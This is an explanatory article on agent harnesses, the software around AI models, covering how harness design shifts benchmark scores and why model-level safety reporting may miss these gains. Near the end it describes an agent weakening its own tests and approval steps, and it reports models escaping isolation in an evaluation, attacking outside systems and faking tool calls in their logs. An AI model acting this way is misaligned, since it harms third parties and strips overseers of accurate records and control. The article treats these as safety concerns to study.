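# Agent scaffolds and the limits of model-level AI reporting

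## The model, the harness and the deployed system

An agent scaffold, which engineers now more often call a harness, is the software around an AI model that lets it take actions. The harness assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and keeps a record of the work so far. Coding assistants, research assistants and many customer-service bots consist of a model inside a harness, and often one company writes the harness while another trains the model. Most laws and voluntary commitments on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) nevertheless call for developers to report on the model. Whether that still makes sense depends on how much of a finished product's ability comes from the model rather than everything around it.

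### What a model does and what a harness adds

A large language model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes it as text in and text out, with no memory between calls and no loop. The model can write a request such as "list the files in this folder", but another program has to carry it out. The word "model" refers to the weights after the developer's standard post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) and before anyone adds software.

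*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes what the harness does in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message instead. Codex does not rely on the server to store earlier calls, so the harness maintains the continuity a user sees by resending the record each time. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which can exceed the context window, the most text (counted in word fragments called tokens) that the model can handle in one call. Past a threshold, the harness therefore replaces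 the record with a shorter one.

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, argue that a language model is not an agent by itself because it runs no persistent loop and needs at least some memory to carry state between calls and some tools to act on its surroundings. Engineers shorten this to "agent = model + harness". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, traces the formula's popularity to a series of articles from the software company LangChain in early 2026. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent may query the model once and take no outside action, so a single model call is the limiting case of an agent.

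The terminology is not yet settled. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) finds no standard definition that distinguishes harnesses from related software such as plug-ins and frameworks. It does cite the documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Some writers use "scaffold" for what a developer prepares before a run, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that then runs. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction because a running harness keeps rebuilding those materials, so "harness" can cover both.

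Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight functions. Four of them, planning, context and memory, tools, and standing instructions on how to work, shape what the agent can do. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach, and a permission model determines which actions need a person's approval. The other two are checks and logs, and the runtime that handles retries, time limits and checkpoints. Gertler and colleagues separate the sandbox from permissions because each can fail while the other holds. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the files within its reach, and approval rules can't contain a process that has escaped. The harness excludes the model's weights and whatever the agent works on, such as a codebase. The list comes from coding agents, and they say its fit to other kinds of agents is still a hypothesis.

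### One bug, with and without a harness

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories. Each task supplies a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the answer. The research institute Epoch AI considers most of the bugs simple.

A bare model given a bug-fixing task receives one prompt and must return a patch, which is a block of text that names the file and gives the line numbers and the lines to delete and insert. The model cannot open another file or run the code, and it gets no error message if a line number is wrong. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, 100 such tasks with 64,000 tokens of context each, including every file that the correct fix changed. GPT-5-nano solved none of them, and models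 in this set-up produced patches with impossible line numbers or patches to files that did not exist. Inside mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers the model a command line and little else, GPT-5-nano solved 31 tasks out of 100.

A log that Anthropic published for an older model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shows how such a loop proceeds. The model first requested a view of the repository's structure. It then wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, and the harness ran the script and returned the result, which confirmed the bug. The model edited the source code and had the script run again to check whether the edit had worked. After twelve steps it submitted a fix that passed the hidden tests; other tasks took more than 100 turns. Anthropic designed the editing tool so that the model could recover from mistakes. The tool replaces a passage only if the quoted text matches exactly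 one place in the file. Otherwise it returns an error message, and the model can use another step to correct a misplaced edit that would have made a one-shot patch fail.

The jump from 0 to 31 probably overstates what the loop contributed, because Raju and colleagues were testing long inputs and their two conditions differed in length as well as in software. The runs inside the harness generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. A stronger model can also do far better without tools. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro no tools, packed as much of each repository as would fit into its prompt, and reported a solve rate of 50.8% on the full benchmark. This was still not a bare model, because a fair amount of software surrounded it. When a repository was too big, one step ranked the files by relevance and removed comments and test files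 to save room. Another step collected eight candidate patches per bug, ran tests on them and chose one, partly by majority vote. The system was hardly an agent, though, since the model never received the results of its own work.

This kind of testing rarely uses a bare model. SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard for comparing language models directly, but even there every model runs inside mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. (It distinguishes the agent's harness from an *evaluation harness*, the infrastructure that hands out tasks and grades the results.) So when a developer reports a model's score on a task with many steps, the score is for that model in a particular harness.

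A deployed system consists of the model and harness, the data they can draw on, the permissions they hold, and an inference budget, which limits the tokens, time or money the agent may use on one task. Two firms can install the same coding agent with the same model and end up with systems that can do very different things, if one only lets the agent propose edits and the other connects it to internal databases and leaves it running overnight. Anthropic and OpenAI supply both the model and the harness in Claude Code and Codex, while the code editor Cursor puts its own harness around models from other companies. The model and harness are not fully separate. Gertler and colleagues note that developers post-train models with particular harnesses, which leaves some of the harness's influence in the weights.

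### What a report on a model contains

Model-level reporting means duties to disclose or notify that apply to a model and that its developer meets by reporting on that model. The developer typically states how much computation was used in training. It also describes its tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and gives the results. The report lists safeguards too, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and using access controls to protect the weights from theft. Developers publish much of this information in a document called a model card.

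*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gives the fullest statement of the assumption behind model-level reporting. The researchers call measures that follow from a model's capability profile "model-level governance", and say this approach treats the profile as "primarily a function of the compute and data" used in training.

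For some years that was a good working assumption. Researchers had found scaling laws, which link training computation to performance, so the inputs to training were a fairly good guide to the result. Training a frontier model also cost so much that only a few companies could do it. Regulators therefore had few companies to deal with and an obvious time to ask for test results, just before release. The laws that Goemans and colleagues cite from the European Union, California and New York concentrate on frontier developers' decisions about their models, although the EU's code of practice also calls for monitoring after release.

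### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues argue that the assumption is weakening because more progress now comes from improvements that do not depend on a better base model. They call these improvements non-model gains and distinguish three kinds.

*System gain* is capability that people add after standard training through tools, harness design or the orchestration of several agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw not yet known to the software's makers. The paper also counts fine-tuning for a narrow use (further training on a small, specialised dataset), which fits slightly awkwardly with the other methods because it changes the model's weights. The paper acknowledges that most systems built on frontier models do not advance the frontier.

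*Inference gain* comes from using more computation while the model is answering, through longer reasoning or many parallel attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen model with about four billion parameters used a new method of this kind and performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. This matters for safeguards because it narrows the gap between the best proprietary models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and developers have a harder time restricting.

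*Asset gain*, the most speculative of the three, arises when someone combines a model with data, expertise or equipment that its developer did not have. The paper's examples mostly involve government assets, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on non-public pathogens and knowledge of nuclear physics. Few actors hold such assets, and secrecy makes the size of the gain very hard to estimate.

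In practice, the gains combine. A hacking agent, for example, may need tools to detect a flaw and a large budget to try many exploits against it. This makes elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do before scoring it, difficult for a developer writing a report. The developer can build good harnesses for its own tests, but it cannot try every harness, budget and dataset that outsiders will use in the years after release. Harnesses also cost little compared with training, and once someone publishes the recipe for a good one, it spreads freely, unlike proprietary weights.

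Davidson, Denain and colleagues raised this worry in 2023 in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, using the term "post-training enhancements" for these additions. They sorted them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They roughly estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved a benchmark score more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. They cite an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, whereas fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They concluded that a regime designed to detect large training runs would not detect such work, and that many more actors could do it.

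Davidson and colleagues used a wider category than the one from 2026, counting instruction training and learning from human feedback as enhancements. Developers now do both routinely, and Goemans and colleagues treat standard post-training as part of the model. Some gains therefore start outside the model and later become part of it. The next model's report can then cover them, late but without any change in the rules.

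That leaves two questions. The first is empirical, and asks whether reports about models leave out capability that matters. Sceptics say that the base model still limits what any harness can achieve, and they can point out that Big Sleep and other celebrated systems ran on models at or near the frontier. If they are right, regulators should keep watching the models. Goemans and colleagues reply that cheap additions let more people get close to that limit, even if they don't raise it. The answer depends on how much capability a harness adds. A few extra points on bug fixing hardly call for a new law, but a harness that takes a model past a danger threshold its developer had reported as uncrossed might, unless the developer's own tests had already allowed for that gain.

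The other, institutional question is whether the duty to report should move from models to deployed systems, or to the companies behind them. Nine of the position paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an obvious stake in the answer, though they propose adding to model-level rules, not removing them. A gap in the present reports would not settle the question, because the few frontier models support many systems that change often, and testing each one costs money. Goemans and colleagues themselves doubt that it would be feasible or useful to hold the makers of ordinary applications, such as language-learning apps and legal assistants, to frontier safety practices.

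## How a harness changes what a fixed model can do

A model's weights don't change after training, but the same model can complete a task in one harness and fail it in another. The harness can affect the outcome only through the text it gives the model and what it does with the text the model returns.

### One pass through the loop

As in Codex, the harness builds a context, calls the model, runs any requested tool and adds the result to its record. Before running a tool, it parses the model's reply for a request in the expected format. If the tool's name or an argument is wrong, the harness may return an error message, or the run may end. After recording the result, the harness stops if the model's output marks the work as finished or if the run has used up its steps, time or tokens.

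Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, reduce this loop to three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. $C_h$ builds the context, $U_h$ carries out the model's output and updates the record, and $T_h$ determines when the run ends. The run starts in a state $s_0$, and for as long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$, meaning "not finished", the harness repeats three steps. First comes the context,

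$$c_t = C_h(s_t),$$

then the model's response,

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t),$$

and then the outcome of acting on it,

$$(o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x).$$

The subscript $t$ counts the passes. The state $s_t$ is everything that carries over from one pass to the next, including the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the outside environment and the remaining budget. $C_h$ selects the context $c_t$ from that state. The sign $\sim$ means that the response $a_t$ is drawn at random from $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$, the probabilities of the responses model $m$ could give to that context. $U_h$ takes the state, the response and the task $x$, and produces the next state and an observation $o_t$, such as a test log. When the run ends, the task's scoring rule $R_x$ turns the whole sequence of steps, $\tau$, into a score $Y = R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1.

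The weights appear only in the middle expression. A harness swap (a change of harness with the model and tasks held fixed) changes $c_t$ but not $\pi_m$. Because each response feeds into the next state, a small difference in the first context can produce a very different run by the fiftieth pass. The definition also counts some model calls as part of the harness. If a harness uses the same model to summarise old work, that call is part of $U_h$.

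*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent loop into six interfaces and separates what the model proposes from what actually happens. One model call can lead to several actions, or to none if the harness rejects the proposal. The paper uses the term *harness-use capability* for how well a model can work with a particular harness. An interface that one model handles easily can be hard for another, so the effect of a harness component also depends on the model.

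### Tools

Tools give the model access to files and feedback on its last step. They also set the format it must use for its requests, and many failures start with that format.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with a fixed loop and changed one part at a time (*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*). They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model in 176 settings, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. To compare tools, they gave the models either a command line alone or a command line plus dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files.

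The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, solved 25.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the full set of tools and 10.2% with only the command line. It kept calling tools that the harness no longer offered, and on Terminal-Bench 66% of its command-line-only runs ended after such calls. The 550B version did better without the dedicated tools (69.4% against 65.8%) and cost about half as much, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command. Without the dedicated tools, the Mistral model lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but solved six more tasks on Terminal-Bench, though that gain could be chance. The dedicated tools also triggered automatic checks after an edit, so the comparison covers slightly more than the choice of tools.

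A harness with many tools can save context by hiding their descriptions behind a search function. Wang and colleagues tested this in MH-Lab, a harness they built whose components can be switched on or off individually. Models found the right tool but called it by name instead of through the separate calling function the harness required, so the harness rejected the request. This happened in 95 of 96 clinical-calculation runs with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which used three times as many tokens for the same score. In Hermes, an existing harness with a similar search function, switching the function off raised the same model's score from 0.17 to 0.50, though on only 12 browser tasks. Someone who saw only the lower scores might well have attributed them to the model instead of the harness.

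### Keeping the work within the context window

Fan and colleagues also compared several ways to handle runs that produce more text than the context window can hold. *Elision* replaces an old tool result with a short stub, *summarisation* has the model condense older messages, and *recall* stores the elided text so the model can retrieve it. Their full strategy used elision first and summarised only if that did not free enough room. In the unmanaged condition, a run that outgrew the window ended with an error.

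The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified for the two strongest models, without management and with the full strategy. The last column gives the gain averaged across all four models and all managed strategies.

| Context window (tokens) | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6.4% → 55.6% | 12.6% → 63.8% | 35.7 points |
| 64,000 | 29.4% → 63.4% | 52.8% → 66.0% | 15.9 points |
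| 96,000 | 51.0% → 66.8% | 66.2% → 68.6% | 5.5 points |
| 128,000 | 59.8% → 65.8% | 67.4% → 68.6% | 2.7 points |

With a 32,000-token window, 78.7% of unmanaged runs overflowed, most of them while the model was still looking for the faulty code. With a 128,000-token window, only 8.7% overflowed. The managed strategies differed much more in cost than in accuracy. So the large gain at the top of the table came mostly from letting runs continue when they would otherwise have stopped, and it shrank as the window grew.

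Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found the same pattern with a package of changes to one harness. The control harness sent the model the full conversation on every call and stopped when it no longer fitted in the context window. The modified harness began shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the newest four in full and only the beginning and end of the others, with a tighter length limit for older ones. It also detected stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way, and prompted the model to try something else. A few fixed rules handled common command problems, such as oversized set-up output filling the context.

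Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a 20,480-token window and a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. The package raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 and the average share of required tests that a patch fixed from 28% to 49%. Without retuning, it also raised complete solutions for three other models, from 22 to 53, from 16 to 25 and from 32 to 54.

With a window of 262,144 tokens, however, the first model solved 102 tasks in the control condition and 101 with the package. The tight window was an artificial limit on a model that could take far more text. In the tight window, the package's runs also used about twice as many model turns and more than three times as much running time, so the two conditions did not have equal computation. Lewis ran each task once per condition, so the study does not measure chance variation between reruns. When Lewis grouped the tasks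 by repository and corrected for multiple tests, the gain in complete solutions on SWE-bench Verified was no longer statistically significant, but the gain in tests fixed still was. On SWE-bench Pro, a second benchmark, complete solutions rose from 31 to 72 of 316, and that gain remained significant after the correction.

The effect of a harness may also depend on the length of the task. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), compaction in a 49,429-token window raised successes on long SWE-bench tasks from 27 to 35 out of 60 in a first batch and from 15 to 19 out of 42 in a second. On short tasks, successes rose from 44 to 45 out of 98. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the effect on long tasks was smaller in the second batch, which the researchers ran after fixing their analysis.

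Medical tasks give similar results. With each request limited to 65,536 tokens, Wang and colleagues switched off summaries in MH-Lab. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 runs on hospital browser tasks, and its average score on those tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. But when the team ran existing harnesses at the models' normal window sizes, summarisation happened in only 2–5% of runs, so it can't explain much of the difference between those harnesses, however useful it is in the runs that need it.

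### Memory and plans

Memory is supposed to make up for the detail lost in compaction, but it hardly did in the study by Fan and colleagues. The recall tool let a model retrieve any result that the harness had replaced with a stub, but in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no model ever used it. Average accuracy with recall was about the same as with elision alone. Only the smallest model in the smallest context window used the tool heavily, and it scored slightly lower on Terminal-Bench with recall than without.

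Memory matters more when the record was never in the context. Wang and colleagues gave agents patient histories of 70 to 100 sessions, stored as files and too long for one context window, and asked for facts such as a dose or a diagnosis. Accuracy fell under every harness as the evidence lay further back. Gertler and colleagues point out that an agent with sound procedures can still go wrong by relying on stale context, so even a good memory store can do harm.

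A harness can help a model keep track of unfinished work by giving it a tool for writing a task list and showing it the current list on every turn. Fan and colleagues found that this raised Nemotron-3 30B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. The share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. The two strongest models' scores dropped by 2.0 and 0.4 points, but their costs fell by about 30%, largely because they did less repeated checking after an edit.

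Planning tools can help larger models too, and size alone doesn't predict which models will stop early without them. On the browser tasks, when Wang and colleagues removed the plan from GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63 and its score fell from 0.18 to almost zero. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed no clear change on the same tasks.

### Checking, retrying and stopping

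A harness can catch errors before they use up more of the budget. Fan and colleagues' harness runs a quick check after each edit to a Python file and adds any syntax errors or undefined names to the tool result. It also gives the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. These features could plausibly help, but neither study measures their separate effects, because Fan and colleagues kept them on throughout and Lewis tested stall detection only as part of the package.

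Better evidence comes from cases where researchers could connect lost tasks to a missing check. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in three production harnesses. One, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on a large set of SWE-bench Verified tasks. When the model hit the cap on the length of a single response, OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. In Claude Code, the model hit that harness's own cap in 52 runs, and Claude Code prompted it to continue. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks in OpenCode with a higher cap, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits the explanation but was not statistically significant.

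In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. They found that each harness had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models.

Stopping rules can affect a model's score even on questions it is able to answer. On the clinical calculations and patient-record questions, Wang and colleagues found that the rate at which harnesses produced any answer differed by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions that every harness had answered, scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of ten combinations of model and task type. One harness, ZeroClaw, ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It also has an optional check for whether the agent has submitted an answer, and turning it on raised the model's score on the patient-record questions from 0.42 to 0.51.

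These gains did not require the model to reason better. The harness kept a run going, accepted a request it might have rejected, or made sure the run produced an answer. The gains therefore support only limited conclusions about dangerous capabilities. A developer that tests a model in a badly matched harness may seriously understate what it can do, and an outsider could recover the difference with few resources. But the same studies give little reason to expect that another context manager will add much once the runs fit in the context window.

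### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Most of these component studies used small or mid-sized models. In September 2026, a large effect appeared with a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. In this benchmark, an agent enters unfamiliar games without instructions and must infer the rules and the goal, then plan effective actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The agent can use what it learns in one move to choose the next, so much of its performance depends on what the harness carries over between moves.

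ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, let Astra carry forward notes it selected. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness, at a cost of $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacted long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000.

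In the notation above, the two harnesses used the same $\pi_m$ but differed in what the state $s_t$ retained and what $C_h$ could draw from it. In the Standard harness, anything Astra had worked out but not put in its notes was gone by the next request, and it might have to work it out again. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports measurements consistent with this account. Over 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its result with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. This suggests that much of the improvement came from keeping the conversation continuous, but the adapter changed both reasoning storage and compaction, and the two scores don't show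 how much each change contributed.

The argument over which score to use had started in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran its own test with retained reasoning and compaction and reported 38.3%, higher than the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure the technical set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep the comparison fair.

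ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet then conceded part of the point. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, even if they differed between providers, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

In its September launch announcement, OpenAI reported the adapter result as the model's score, stating that Astra reached the benchmark's ceiling at 99.9%. It also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who credits the model with "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" because it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize published both scores and labeled each with its harness. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, ARC Prize also cautioned that ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test in closed environments and that saturating it does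 not prove artificial general intelligence.

For a customer who can use the adapter's features, 99.9% is the more informative number. But it is a poor basis for ranking Astra against models tested in the Standard harness, and TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage made this mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later headline, which credits the harness "not the model", overstates the harness's role, since Sol had similar help in July and reached only 38.3%. From Sol to Astra, the score rose by about 55 points in the Standard harness and by about 62 with retained reasoning and compaction. Changing the harness raised Sol's score by about 31 points and Astra's by about 37. These figures are rough because OpenAI ran Sol's second test itself and its settings may not match the September adapter exactly, but they indicate that both changes had a large effect and that the change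 of model had the larger one.

### Where the model ends

The adapter also shows that a model can be hard to separate from its harness. The hidden reasoning state is not part of the weights, but a customer can't build it independently because it depends on a feature of OpenAI's service. Training makes the model and harness even harder to separate.

Models that developers post-train with a particular harness pick up the habits it rewards. Nemotron-3 30B, for example, requested tools that no longer existed. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), cited by Liu and Han, found that models fine-tuned on the runs of one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the base models varied far less. Some of the score that seems to come from such a model's weights is therefore available only in the harness it was trained with.

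Losses on that scale don't seem to be typical of frontier products. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs in Claude Code, which is made by the same company. It solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, but the difference was not significant after correction. Removing either the editing tools or the command line from Claude Code left the older Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. A test this small could miss a modest dependence on Claude Code, but a 29-point drop would have been hard to overlook.

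Some work that a harness used to do can move into the model's weights. *Context as a Tool* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model post-trained to condense its own working history. The model solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified while its context stayed at around 35,000 tokens, whereas the ordinary agent loop soon filled the context window. Software still has to replace the old text with the shorter version, but the model has learned to do the condensing. A harness component that helps one generation of models may therefore add little to the next, and a comparison between the two generations would credit the improvement to the model.

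A model can also change its harness. Gertler and colleagues report that frontier coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and configuration. Ordinary products have mild forms of this. Claude Code, for example, can keep a memory file across sessions, so an agent's notes from one session can affect its behaviour in the next. Project instructions, tool settings and permission rules can also change, subject to the authority of the user or organisation.

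The effect of changing a harness depends on which part changes. Editing stored notes changes the model's input, editing a test changes how the harness evaluates the work, and widening a permission changes what the agent can access. In a hypothetical example from Gertler and colleagues, an agent first changes a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step for that tool. No single edit has to look like a loss of control, but together they weaken the checks and expand the agent's powers. Gertler and colleagues call this *progressive envelope degradation*.

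They offer the sequence as a hypothetical, and the nearest real case they cite matches it only in part. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation bypassed their isolation controls and compromised outside systems. An independent investigation found that agents had shared ways of faking tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some faking, all of it on a small scale. The investigators saw attempts to alter earlier entries in the record but did not establish that any succeeded. The faking interfered with the logs, which are part of the harness, but did not amount to self-improvement.

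After the same incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation and found that its models' measured tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could be more than a hundred times lower in a production harness with its usual instructions than in the research set-up. This is a developer's preliminary result on one evaluation, so the multiplier may not hold elsewhere. But if a harness restrains a model anywhere near that much, an agent that can edit its harness may be able to remove the restraint. The definition by Wang and colleagues assumes that $C_h$, $U_h$ and $T_h$ stay fixed during a run. If a system rewrites them, a test of the released harness may not describe the harness in use later in the run.

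## Measuring how much the harness adds

Researchers can measure how much the harness, the software around a model, adds to the model's performance by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. They can also swap the harness and compare scores. Such swaps have changed scores by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points, so a reported gain means little without details of the comparison.

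### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point rise on a maths test and a ten-point rise on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit, and in 2023 they chose training compute because scaling laws link it to general capability. They calculate an enhancement's *compute-equivalent gain* in four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with an amount of compute $C$, without the enhancement.
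2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same $C$, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the enhancement.
4. Divide to get the gain, $C'/C$.

The method assumes efficient training, so $C$ and $C'$ are the smallest amounts of compute that would reach those scores. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would.

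Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and published results often lacked the information required for the third step, so they often settled for a lower bound. If an enhanced model beats an ordinary one that took $k$ times as much compute to train, the gain must be greater than $k$. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3 took an estimated 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests is above 20.

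The table gives some of their estimates. The costs cover computation only and leave out engineers' time.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
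| LATS, an agent harness | over 10 on HumanEval, a coding test | 0 | about 80 |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | about 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the gains they estimated were above 5, and many were above 20. They had little confidence in any single figure but thought the figures were informative in aggregate. A gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help with many tasks while an enhancement often helps with only a few. They could not say how the gains change as models grow, or how much several enhancements would provide together.

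The ratio can also exaggerate a method's benefit. On a task where ordinary training helps very little, a model would need enormous extra compute to gain even a few points, so any method that produces those points gets a huge ratio. This probably accounts for some of InstructGPT's ratio of 3,900.

There is little evidence on harnesses in particular. Davidson and colleagues tabulated three scaffolding techniques but had enough data to estimate the gain for only one, LATS, which multiplied the running cost by about 80. All the estimates describe systems from 2023 or earlier. Making the same kind of estimate for a current harness would require a series of comparable models with known training compute. The 2026 comparisons of whole harnesses report differences in percentage points instead.

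### Large gaps between harnesses

Comparing harnesses on the same model doesn't require a scaling curve, and some comparisons have found large differences. In *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), a benchmark of industrial mobile-app development, no configuration completed more than 12% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 12% in Cursor and 2% in OpenCode.

On SWE-bench Pro, the same model scored 45.9% in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes both figures from a leaderboard published by Morph, a software vendor. The paper also cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran models in two harnesses on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL Generalist. The same switch lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12% and o4-mini's by nearly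 48 points.

Different teams built these public harnesses with different budgets, so it's unclear which part of a harness caused the gaps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three models that had similar scores on a coding leaderboard (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1). They ran each model twice in each of three harness configurations on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal configuration neither compressed the context nor retried failed tool calls. The second did both, and the fullest also checked each step and could roll back to an earlier state. Going from the minimal harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, whereas changing the model within one harness changed them by 2.5 to 5.0 points.

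Office work shows similar gaps. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven existing harnesses on 274 general tasks, such as cleaning sales data or checking claims against a company policy, and gave partial credit for completed parts. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. (Liu and Han quote a 23.8-point spread among six harnesses from the same project. In the results for seven harnesses, the averages over all models and tasks span 6.6 points.)

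The choice of harness mattered more when Yao and colleagues counted only fully completed jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score varied by 6.6 points between harnesses, while its rate of fully completed jobs varied by 9.1 points. The harness with the best average score often did not have the highest completion rate.

*OfficePrism*, a 2027 conference paper by Liu, Luo and colleagues, compared ten models on 420 Chinese-language office tasks using five harnesses. It tested each model with two ways of presenting the tools. The gap between a model's best and worst harness had a median of 8.6 points and ranged from 3.5 to 15.4.

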